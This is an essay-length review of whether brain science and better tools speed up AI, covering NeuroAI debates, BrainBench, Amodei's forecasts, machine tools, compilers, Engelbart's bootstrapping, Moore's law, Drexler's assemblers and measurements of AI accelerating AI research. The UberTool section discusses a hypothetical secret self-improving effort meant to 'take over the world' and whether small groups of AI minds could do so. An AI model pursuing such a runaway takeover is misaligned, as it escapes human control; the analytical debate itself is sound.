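*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) defended the value of neuroscience the year the transformer appeared. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist by training, had co-founded the AI company DeepMind. The paper describes the brain as the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible, and as a rich source of ideas for algorithms. Hassabis and colleagues wrote only that understanding brains "could play a vital role" in building intelligent machines, whereas Allen thought the understanding had to come first.

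*What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) examines the historical claims and concludes that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain, and that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. Murray's *The promise of NeuroAI* quotes Gershman's explanation that the structure of a problem constrains an algorithm more than the brain does, because engineers are paid to solve the problem. Murray's example is the Kalman filter, which estimates something, such as a spacecraft's position, from noisy measurements. An electrical engineer discovered it, aerospace engineers refined it, and neuroscientists later adopted it as a theory of what brains do.

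According to *The neurobiology of deep reinforcement learning*, AI pioneers drew on research on animal behaviour to develop a mathematical theory of learning from reward, which biologists then used to study how brains learn. Early neural network research therefore does seem to have drawn on neuroscience, while Gershman's account fits the period since 2017 better.

Neuroscience could still matter more to AI in future. Zador and colleagues think larger models are unlikely to overcome three weaknesses. AI performs poorly in the physical world, and no robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Most AI systems stop learning once their training ends, whereas a doctor learns from every patient. AI also needs enormous amounts of energy and data. Brains have none of these weaknesses, so Zador and colleagues recommend studying how they avoid them.

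A common objection is that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, a 2023 paper also led by Anthony Zador, replies that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that aircraft designers aren't trying to match everything a bird can do, while many AI researchers do want to match human intelligence. This is a good answer if the goal is a machine with every human ability. The tool loop needs less, because T3 requires only that machines surpass people at designing machines. It is also risky to infer that engineers must learn a skill from brains because brains have it, as people once did with language.

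### Forecasts that AI would have to wait

In 2016 Engadget predicted that gaps in knowledge about the mind would delay AI, because engineers first had to understand what they were trying to imitate. Becker similarly concluded in 2025 that if human-level intelligence requires something as powerful as the brain, with an equivalent of its connections to a body and the world, then artificial general intelligence is "a long, long way off". He quotes the zoologist Matthew Cobb, who wrote that the singularity would remain science fiction for decades or even centuries, because even the simplest brains are far more complex than any machine people can imagine.

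Becker also compared AI with the aims of the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave the field its name. The organisers wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. Becker wrote that seventy years later no program could do all four, and quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned in 2024 that another "AI winter", a long period of stagnation, might be near.

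AI has not stagnated since. Zador and colleagues, who want the field to try other approaches, acknowledged in October 2026 that frontier models were improving rapidly. Language models pass professional examinations, write and debug working code, and solve open problems in mathematics. Researchers built them without first producing a theory of cognition, and the models do not resemble people very closely. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a longer report on the same workshop, describes current models as biologically, cognitively and developmentally implausible.

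This is strong evidence against Allen's premise, at least for intellectual work. It is weaker evidence against Becker, whose forecast applied only if a machine needs something like a brain, and who accepted that there are theoretical arguments that general intelligence could be built on ordinary computers. That condition now looks doubtful, though it may still hold for physical skills, and Fellous and colleagues suspect that general intelligence requires a body. Engadget was also writing about consciousness, and solving mathematical problems doesn't show that a machine is conscious.

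Kurzweil therefore got the order of the brain loop wrong. Engineers built machines with many human abilities before neuroscientists could explain human intelligence, or even a worm's. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake may be real, but it no longer gives much reason to expect slow progress in AI. It remains a serious objection to whole brain emulation, because a language model's success at mathematics doesn't show which details of a brain engineers need to copy.

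### Predicting the results of experiments

The success of AI raises the possibility that smarter machines will lead to better brain science, rather than the reverse. Panellists at a discussion held by Wu Tsai Neuro, a research institute at Stanford, disagreed about whether neuroscience would inspire future AI, but agreed that AI tools could greatly advance neuroscience.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested one such ability in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They built a benchmark called BrainBench from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Each of its 200 main items pairs a real abstract with a copy that has the same background and methods but a different result, for example an increase instead of a decrease, or two brain regions with their roles exchanged. The task is to pick the real abstract, so random guessing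 would score about 50 percent.

The team measured how well each model predicted each version, based on the probability it gave to each successive piece of text, and counted the better-predicted version as the model's choice. Fifteen models averaged 81.4 percent correct. The 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4 percent, or 66.2 percent when the team counted only answers from the fifth of participants who rated themselves most expert on the item. If test-takers knew some answers and guessed the rest, these averages would correspond to knowing about 63 percent of the answers for the models and about 27 percent for the neuroscientists.

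The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the altered results, so they must have been using the rest of the abstract. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that the models had memorised the papers. Drafts of papers from early 2023 were more likely than drafts of later papers to be in the training data, but the models did no better on the early papers. The models and the neuroscientists tended to find different items difficult, and Luo and colleagues report that combining the judgments of both gives better results than using either alone. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, a 2025 follow-up, examines such combinations on 100 items written by the language model GPT-4, where the models' lead over the neuroscientists was smaller.

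A model can score well without much resembling a scientist. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes small models trained on neuroscience papers with the text reversed. One with only 124 million adjustable numbers matched the experts, and one with 774 million beat them. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) corrected errors in that experiment and found no advantage for reversed text, but the small models still rivalled or beat the experts. The models seem to have learned which results usually go with which methods, without anyone giving them a theory of the brain.

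BrainBench is also easier than predicting an experiment's result before anyone runs it. Scientists write an abstract once they know the result, and may choose the background to suit it. The neuroscientists in the study could use the same hints, so this doesn't explain why the models beat them, but a researcher planning an experiment has no finished abstract to read. The models also didn't have to propose an experiment or come up with the possible results. Luo and colleagues hope that later systems will help scientists choose experiments, and expect people to keep providing the explanations.

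### Models of neural activity

Other AI systems learn from recordings of brains. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, which Andreas Tolias and colleagues at Stanford created in 2025. They recorded neurons while mice watched action films and trained a model on the recordings. The model can predict how the neurons would respond to images the mice have never seen. Researchers can test far more images on such a model than on a mouse, then check the most interesting ones in a living animal.

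Meta's TRIBE v2, released in 2026, does something similar for people, but in much less detail. According to The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*, the model draws on more than 1,000 hours of functional MRI recordings from 720 people who watched films, listened to podcasts or read. Given a new film, sound or text, it predicts the pattern of blood oxygen across the cortex. Functional MRI cannot show individual neurons, so even a perfect prediction would not reveal what they are doing.

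Both are foundation models, large AI systems that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* reports that some models of neural activity carry over partly from one species, brain region or task to another. This suggests that neural activity follows general rules that a machine can learn. Researchers might be able to extract those rules from the models, which would be a step towards B3.

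Neuroscientists are divided about whether AI models of the brain will help explain it, as The Transmitter's *AI in neuroscience* noted in November 2026. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick objects that "you can't explain one black box with another black box". A team that trains a network to imitate the cortex may end up with two systems it doesn't understand. The Transmitter also points out that ChatGPT's developers know the strength of every connection in it, which is more than any connectome records about a brain, but still don't deeply understand how it works.

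However, researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, change any connection and repeat an experiment exactly, which they can't do with a brain. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, notes that AI models were not built to explain the brain, but proposes studying them as biologists study flies and mice, by altering them and seeing what happens. This seems a reasonable answer to Pavlick, provided that researchers test what they find in real brains, because an artificial network can produce the same behaviour in a different way, as happened when Brunton and Tuthill's team made a worm's connectome walk like a fly.

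The supply of data also limits these models. The Transmitter's *AI can’t solve the brain without data that fit together* attributes the first brain foundation models to years of slow work on common data standards, which AI cannot do for the field. The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain’s complexity* calls for shared archives and large computing centres, and acknowledges that they need funding.

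The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* reported in April 2026 that startups such as Edison Scientific, and projects inside Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI, were racing to automate discovery from large datasets. It warned that their tools might deliver "answers without insight". Such answers may be enough for medicine, where a doctor could use a reliable prediction of which patients will respond to a drug without knowing why they do.

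### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to act as a virtual biologist that directs experiments and invents new methods, as well as predicting results. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which shares its title with Becker's chapter, he forecasts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology, including neuroscience, into 5 to 10 years. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

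Amodei, who once built probes for recording neurons, argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Many are tools, such as CRISPR, which edits genes, or optogenetics, which lets researchers make neurons fire with light. He thinks more talent could raise the rate at least tenfold, because the same few people often make several of these discoveries and many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most such discoveries also don't depend on one another, so teams could pursue many of them at once.

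These reasons are suggestive, but each has another explanation. Scientists who succeed repeatedly may have better laboratories and more funding as well as more talent. CRISPR looks like an obvious opportunity only in hindsight, since biologists in the 1980s could not have known which of the many oddities in bacteria would prove useful. More intelligence would probably have helped them choose, but it is hard to infer a factor of ten from that.

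Amodei acknowledges that cells and animals grow at their own speed, good data are often scarce, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and clinical trials and laws take time. He is very sceptical that even powerful AI could produce a century of progress in one year. Suppose a treatment depends on six animal experiments that each take a year and build on the one before. However fast the AI thinks, the experiments will take at least six years unless someone finds a quicker kind, but a million virtual biologists could work on hundreds of other treatments in the meantime.

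In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter finds Amodei too cautious because he seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei's reason, given in a footnote to the essay, is that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, even though AI will probably help to build better AI.

In neuroscience, Amodei expects faster progress in drugs and genetics, in measuring and controlling neurons, in computational theory and in behavioural treatment, which he thinks could together lead to cures for most mental illness. He also expects ideas from AI to help, citing a mechanism that researchers first found in artificial networks and others later found in the brains of mice. Although he is very optimistic about AI, he treats uploading a human mind as a much harder problem that would probably take longer than 5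 to 10 years even with powerful AI.

It is too early to judge the forecast. In 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further, so by his account the period his forecast covers had not yet begun. Since 2024, researchers have shown that AI can help with particular steps of research. It traces neurons in brain maps, predicts the activity of neurons in the mouse visual cortex, and picks the real result of an experiment more often than neuroscientists do. These results do not show how often biologists make discoveries as important as CRISPR, and the tenfold increase in that rate is still a forecast.

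A tenfold speedup in neuroscience would restart the brain loop only if the discoveries also led to better AI. Zador and colleagues expect they would, for example by making robots more adaptable and computers more efficient. But language models have improved greatly since 2017 with little help from new discoveries about the brain, so AI may speed up brain science without improving much as a result.

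## Have tools sped up the making of better tools?

Engineers have used machines to build better machines since the Industrial Revolution, so this feedback loop has a much longer record than the one between faster tools and brain research.

### Machine tools

In the 1770s the English ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine for boring cylinders, which James Watt had struggled to get made accurately enough for his steam engine. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, reported that one cylinder 50 inches across was accurate to within the thickness of an old shilling, roughly a twentieth of an inch. Wilkinson then bought one of Watt's first engines to blow air into an iron furnace, so the engine that better tools had made possible helped produce iron for more tools.

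A machine can make parts more accurate than its own, partly because workers can make flat metal plates without a flat plate to copy. The engineer Joseph Whitworth promoted a method for doing this in 1840. A worker coats one plate with dye, rubs it against another and scrapes away the high spots that the dye reveals. Two plates can fit each other perfectly while one bulges and the other is hollow, so the worker adds a third plate and compares every pair. All the pairs can fit only when every plate is flat. Workshops used such plates to check the beds of lathes and planing machines, which then cut straighter parts for the next machines.

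In 1856 Whitworth told fellow engineers that his workshop could easily work to a ten-thousandth of an inch. That is about 500 times finer than Wilkinson's cylinder, so precision had doubled roughly every nine years. The comparison is crude, because a huge cylinder is harder to make accurately than a small part. Still, tools clearly did help make better tools, even starting from poor equipment. The process also depended on things other than tools, including coal, iron, customers such as the railways, and workers who did the scraping by hand.

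### Compilers

Programmers had to write the first compilers in machine instructions or something close to them. Once they had a working compiler, they could write a better one in the new, easier language and use the old one to translate it. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for Lisp, an early programming language, in Lisp itself. They ran the compiler on an interpreter, a slower program that carries out code directly, and had the compiler translate its own code.

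An optimising compiler also makes the programs it translates run faster, so it can speed itself up by translating its own code. Repeating this brings no further gain, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). A compiler must not change what a program does, so when it translates itself, the result is a faster compiler that finds exactly the same improvements as before.

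Yudkowsky allowed for one exception, a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried every improvement it knows. If it became 20 percent faster, it could try more of them in its next round. But if the extra gain were proportional to the extra speed, the total speedup would rise to 24 percent, then 24.8 percent, and never pass 25 percent.

In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated how quickly compilers had improved. After about 36 years of research, compiler optimisation made typical programs about four times as fast, which amounts to doubling their speed every 18 years. Hardware was then doubling it about every 18 months, so most of the gain in speed came from faster chips. Proebsting's estimate leaves out how much easier compilers made it to write programs, which was probably the larger benefit and is much harder to measure.

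### Chip-design software

Intel's engineers laid out the 2,300 transistors of the company's first microprocessor by hand in 1971. Chips soon became too complicated for that, so engineers wrote programs to simulate circuits, place the parts and route the wires between them. They designed each generation of chips with software running on the previous one, which is Kurzweil's example.

In the late 1990s Sematech, the American chip makers' research consortium, estimated that the number of transistors on a chip was rising by 58 percent a year, while the number a single designer could handle was rising by 21 percent. At those rates, a company that designed every chip from scratch would have needed about 31 percent more designers each year. Companies avoided much of that increase by reusing old designs and by giving more of each chip to memory, which is highly repetitive.

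Vinge had described a future in which this gap stopped computers from improving. Computers kept improving, but only because companies kept finding ways around the gap and hiring more engineers. Design software also leaves most of the manufacturing unchanged. Even with faster computers, companies still have to pay for factories, purify silicon, and run physical trials of new production processes.

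### Engelbart's plan

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out to create such a loop. In a 1962 report he proposed using computers to help people understand and solve complicated problems. A worker at a screen would build a network of linked statements, and the computer would track the links, search them and check for inconsistencies. Several people at separate screens could work on the same material at once and merge their versions afterwards.

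Engelbart wanted computer programmers to be the first users because they already worked with computers and their results were easy to judge by testing their programs. The researchers were programmers too, so any tool that helped programmers would help them build the next tool. He recommended going for the quickest gains first and using them to reach the later ones.

Engelbart called this method bootstrapping. According to the Computer History Museum, his wider hope was that people would share their refinements and so raise their "collective IQ". With money from NASA and then from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, he built a laboratory that had about 30 staff by 1969.

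In *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, Bardini and Friedewald (2002) describe how Engelbart's team developed the mouse and then the On-Line System, in which people could write, edit, schedule and run programs in one place. Engelbart demonstrated it at a computer conference in San Francisco on 9 December 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The staff did their daily work on the system and later added electronic mail and a permanent, searchable archive called the Journal, which collected more than 30,000 entries in five years.

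### Why the laboratory did not pull ahead

Engelbart planned to extend the loop to more users through the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. In 1967 he volunteered to run the network's information centre, hoping that people at other sites would adopt the On-Line System to use the centre. Most of them only wanted a library. They chose simpler programs for mail, so hardly anyone outside the laboratory ever used the Journal or its mail system.

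Richard Watson, one of the managers, identified a likely reason in a 1973 internal memo. The staff had tended to see the network's needs in terms of their own system, and so had sometimes misjudged them. This is a weakness of bootstrapping itself, because people who test a tool on themselves learn mainly what suits them. Engelbart's staff were experts who had trained themselves to use an unusual system, including a five-key keyset played in chords, and they learned much less about what a newcomer would put up with. Watson also found it hard to run a dependable service on software that the researchers kept changing.

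The laboratory had problems that had little to do with its tools. Several of the engineers who created the On-Line System left in 1970 and 1971 for a new Xerox research centre nearby. In 1972 Engelbart started compulsory weekly discussion groups on personal and organisational development. Some members used them to complain that Engelbart announced ideas without consulting anyone, and a visiting consultant reported a clash of values among the staff. Many of the staff then attended seminars run by EST, a self-help organisation, and Bardini and Friedewald report that some gave up research and moved to communes.

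ARPA's support dwindled during the 1970s. According to Silicon Valley Watcher's *Exclusive interview with seminal 1960s computer visionary Doug Engelbart*, Engelbart had lost all his funding at the institute by 1979 after an unfavourable peer review, and the rise of the personal computer had made his approach look outdated. By then the engineers at Xerox had built personal computers with mice and windows, and other companies later sold such machines worldwide. Engelbart's inventions spread widely, but his team gained no lasting lead from them.

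### The UberTool exchange

On 12 November 2008 Hanson asked his readers to imagine an investor considering UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements secret, use each version to build the next, and reveal itself only when its costs are so low that it can "take over the world". Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

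Hanson thought such loops were common and normally harmless. One type of tool aids another if people use the first to improve the second, and these links often form cycles. When a cycle is short and its links are strong, the tools may improve together very quickly for a time. But the favourable conditions usually run out, and Hanson counted no more than three times in human history when such loops had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

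The next day Hanson suggested that Engelbart had come closest to carrying out the plan. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone else and had led a skilled team for years. Yet the team did not seem to become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He then asked why anyone should worry that a small group of AI minds would succeed where UberTool would fail.

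Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have done it, but for a different reason. He thought Engelbart had misjudged which part of intellectual work is hard. A word processor makes it easier to move text around, but the writer's brain still has to come up with the argument. If Engelbart overestimated the share of effort that went into fighting the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20 percent would really be 2 percent. In Yudkowsky's view, only the part of the gain that helps people make the next improvement matters for a runaway.

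He added that the laboratory depended on the rest of the world for its chips, its electricity and most of its ideas. If a team creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent boost to its own work raises its overall rate of progress by half a percent.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computers made an office worker only 10 percent more productive than in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that office work was the wrong test, since few of its gains go back into making tools. He thought the effect would have been different with a mouse that raised its user's IQ by one point with every click. He thought the same of a machine that could do the inventing itself, because the feedback loop would then include the hard part of the work.

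Yudkowsky's percentages are illustrations, and nobody seems to have measured how much faster the On-Line System made its builders. The case also involves only one laboratory, which had unusual management problems. It is still useful evidence about T2, the premise that better tools shorten the work of making the next ones, because few groups have pursued that aim so directly. It provides little evidence about T3 and T4, in which machines replace the designers. Hanson's point about small insights could also apply to those machines if the only way they can learn what works is to have many people try it.

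### Moore's law and its growing bill

The chip industry provides a much larger test. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. Ten years later, as Becker recounts in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Moore changed the interval to two years, and it stayed close to that for decades. Over that time engineers' computers became far more powerful. If better tools alone had set the pace, the interval should have shrunk.

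Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, examined what it cost to keep the interval steady. They treat growth as the product of two quantities:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Moore's law, a doubling every two years, amounts to growth of about 35 percent a year. To estimate the number of researchers, the team added up the research spending of the main chip makers and equipment suppliers and divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers. The result is the number of researchers that all this money could have hired, including the money that companies spent on computers and laboratory equipment.

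By 2014, research effort on chips was 18 times as high as in 1971, while chips were improving at the same percentage rate. Research productivity had therefore fallen to one-eighteenth of its earlier level, halving about every ten years. The 18-fold increase in effort was needed even with the help of far better computers.

Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and on these figures each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. By a rough calculation, if the industry had kept its 1971 workforce and nothing else had changed, density would have doubled only ten times in the same period, and the tenth doubling would have taken nearly seven years. Chips would have become about a thousand times denser instead of about three million times.

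Some of the research spending went into other goals, such as new products or lower power consumption, so the figure of 18 may be too high. The result also depends on measuring growth in percentages. A unit of research added well over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971. But forecasters of a singularity usually expect percentage growth to continue or increase, so Bloom and colleagues' measure is the right test of that claim.

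Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, attributes their paper's fame to this pattern.

The contribution of better computers is harder to estimate. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or received machines from 2018 in sealed boxes. He put the doubling time at 18 months and guessed that it would become 19 months with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones, but said he had never worked at Intel and was open to correction.

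His guess about the old computers is probably too low. By 2008 a chip could have close to a billion transistors, and engineers could hardly have checked such a design on computers built to handle designs a hundred times simpler. His guess about the new ones is more plausible, since the engineers would still have had to build factories and test processes. A tool can therefore be necessary to keep up the pace of progress without being able to increase it. Yudkowsky contrasted this situation with one in which the engineers are themselves programs running on the chips they design, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion.

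Kurzweil can reply that the growing workforce is part of the feedback, and chip sales did pay for much of the research. But the researchers came from the rest of the economy, and the workforce grew 18-fold in 43 years. That is about 7 percent a year, much faster than the world's population or economy has grown. An industry can expand at that rate for decades while it is small, but not indefinitely, unless machines can take over the research.

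### Drexler's assemblers

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed a machine that would need far less from outside. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described assemblers, molecular machines that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in precise positions. They could make almost any stable structure, including more assemblers. Drexler imagined one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same and raw materials did not run out, there would be more than 68 billion assemblers after ten hours.

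The number of assemblers would grow very fast, but the last would be no better than the first, and someone would still have to design an improved model. In Yudkowsky's view, mature assemblers could escape much of the dependence that held Engelbart back, because they could make their own parts and solar cells. He expected such assemblers to arrive gradually. A factory might make 90 or even 99 percent of its own parts and still have to buy an expensive chip.

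Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers could never work. He said that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control them all. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so there would not be room for them all. They would also stick to the atoms they were carrying and could not let go at the right moment.

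Drexler replied in an exchange of letters published in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler, he said, would bring whole molecules together in the right position, where they would react through ordinary chemistry. Enzymes and ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, already do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and that they could not build a silicon crystal or a steel part. Drexler said that his machines would work in dry conditions, with conveyors and positioning arms like a factory's.

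Smalley's argument about fingers described Drexler's proposal poorly, and ribosomes show that molecular machines can build complicated things from instructions. But ribosomes became weaker evidence for Drexler's design as he moved further from biology to answer the objection about water. In 2006, a US National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would be able to make, and recommended experiments.

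Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built an assembler. Physicists have been able to move single atoms with the tip of a microscope since 1989, but they cannot use one such microscope to build another. Chemists have made simple molecular machines that join a few building blocks in a set order, much more slowly than a ribosome does.

Researchers have made more progress on the starting point Drexler suggested in 1981, which was to design new proteins and use them to build the first molecular tools. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer, which is now routine. These proteins generally work in water, as Smalley would have expected, and no one has used them to make the dry, rigid machinery that Drexler's later designs require. Engineers would have to build the first such machine with tools that cannot copy themselves.

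## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was weak because the computer moved text around while people did the thinking. Language models can do some of that thinking. They write code, run experiments and suggest changes to the software used to train later models. Since 2025, several organisations have tried to measure how much this speeds up AI research.

### Code that trains the next model

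In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a program that uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to improve computer code. Gemini proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe applying it to software that helps train Gemini itself. This software splits large matrix multiplications into pieces that fit on a chip. AlphaEvolve found a way to choose the pieces that made the code 23 percent faster on average than the engineers' version, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

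The second figure is much smaller because this code took up only a small part of training time. Code that runs 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time. If that saved 1 percent of the total, the code must have accounted for about 5 percent of training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it run instantly, training would have become only about 5 percent shorter.

Yudkowsky's optimising compiler stops improving after one round because it finds the same improvements every time. AlphaEvolve can find new ones, since Google can run it with a more capable Gemini each year. But the 1 percent saving contributes very little to making the next Gemini more capable, so this feedback loop is weak. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and wrote that each cycle takes months.

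Later models have produced larger savings. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, OpenAI credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to cut the cost of running models for customers by 20 percent. Any chips this frees up can run research experiments instead.

The gains in tests are larger still. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The test is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how much they would speed up a real training run. Code that can become 52 times faster was very inefficient to begin with, whereas engineers have usually already tuned the software behind their most expensive runs.

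### Task speed, output and pace

Claims that AI speeds up AI research can refer to an increase in any of three quantities. Task speed is how fast someone finishes a given piece of work. Output per researcher is how much useful research each person completes in, say, a month. The pace of AI progress is how quickly the models improve.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 40 go into writing code. An assistant that makes coding four times as fast cuts those 40 hours to 10 and the project to 70, so the researcher can complete only 43 percent more projects. Whether the models then improve 43 percent faster depends on the rest of the company. If every project needs a week on chips that are already fully booked, the extra projects will have to wait and the pace will hardly change. But faster coding may also let researchers try projects that once took too long to be worth starting,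 and one of those may matter more than all the others.

AI development can also speed up because a company buys more chips or hires more people. Measuring AI's contribution requires estimating how fast the models would have improved without it. This is much harder than timing a task, and most published figures cover task speed, output or the amount of work people give to AI.

### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

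OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on individual tasks. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI programs that carry out whole tasks, succeed on their own at tasks researchers give them. The success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied widely by kind of work. The two figures below for technical questions and training environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

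| Kind of work | Tasks that agents finished on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 percent |
| Answering technical questions | 72 percent |
| Launching training runs | 35 percent |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29 percent |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25 percent |

Researchers choose which tasks to give AI agents, and their choices change over time. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these changes may explain part of the improvement. They could also lead to understating the improvement, if researchers give harder work to agents they have come to trust.

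The time researchers save at a 46 percent success rate also depends on how long they spend checking and redoing the agents' work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that people must correct. Suppose a researcher gives agents 100 three-hour tasks, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the 54 that failed. The checking takes 50 hours and the redoing 162, so the work takes 212 hours instead of 300, which is about 1.4 times as fast. If checking took an hour and a half per task, the total would be 312 hours, slightly more than without the agents.

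In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the same data to argue that forecasters overestimate AI. He writes that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can grade, whereas real research work is messier.

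This is a strong objection to forecasts that use a benchmark to infer the length of real tasks agents can complete. It is weaker as an argument that the agents are of little use, because it depends on requiring an 80 percent success rate. The same agents succeed almost half the time on tasks more than ten times as long. An agent that fails half the time still saves work if a researcher can check its results quickly, though even 80 percent may be too low when mistakes are hard to spot.

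Researchers at OpenAI use the agents heavily. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices. Infobae reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. These figures measure effort, and 11 times as much agent labour does not necessarily produce 11 times as much research.

### Ideas and open-ended research

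Coding is only one part of AI research. Epoch AI, a research group, lists more than sixty research tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. OpenAI used this list to classify its agents' work in an earlier report, published in September. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), use had grown in every category since January, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of what the agents produced.

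People also still came up with most of the ideas. Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said their own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. OpenAI's researchers think they are still better than the agents at judging which ideas are worth pursuing, although one had no confidence that this would last.

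Agents have also had trouble with open-ended research, where no automatic test can score the results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI research measure progress only on narrow tasks with easily verified results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' authors rejected both results.

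Two projects are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors may judge harshly when someone else answers their question. But if people must repeat much of an agent's work before they can trust its conclusions, faster engineering does little to increase output.

### Developers who felt faster

The best-known experiment on how much AI helps people work gives reason to distrust researchers' own estimates. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave 16 experienced software developers 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, but afterwards the developers believed it had shortened the tasks by about 20 percent.

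This study measured task speed with the tools of early 2025, on large projects where the developers had years of experience and the AI had none. It is a poor guide to how much AI helps now. The gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed is the more lasting result, because people may misjudge newer tools too.

When METR tried to repeat the trial, the method no longer worked properly. METR (2026) reported that by February 2026 developers expected so much from AI that the study was missing many of the tasks on which it would help most, and probably some of AI's keenest users. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made this worse. METR concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound on the true effect. These gaps suggest that developers' opinion of the tools had changed, though the first trial showed that such opinions can be wrong.

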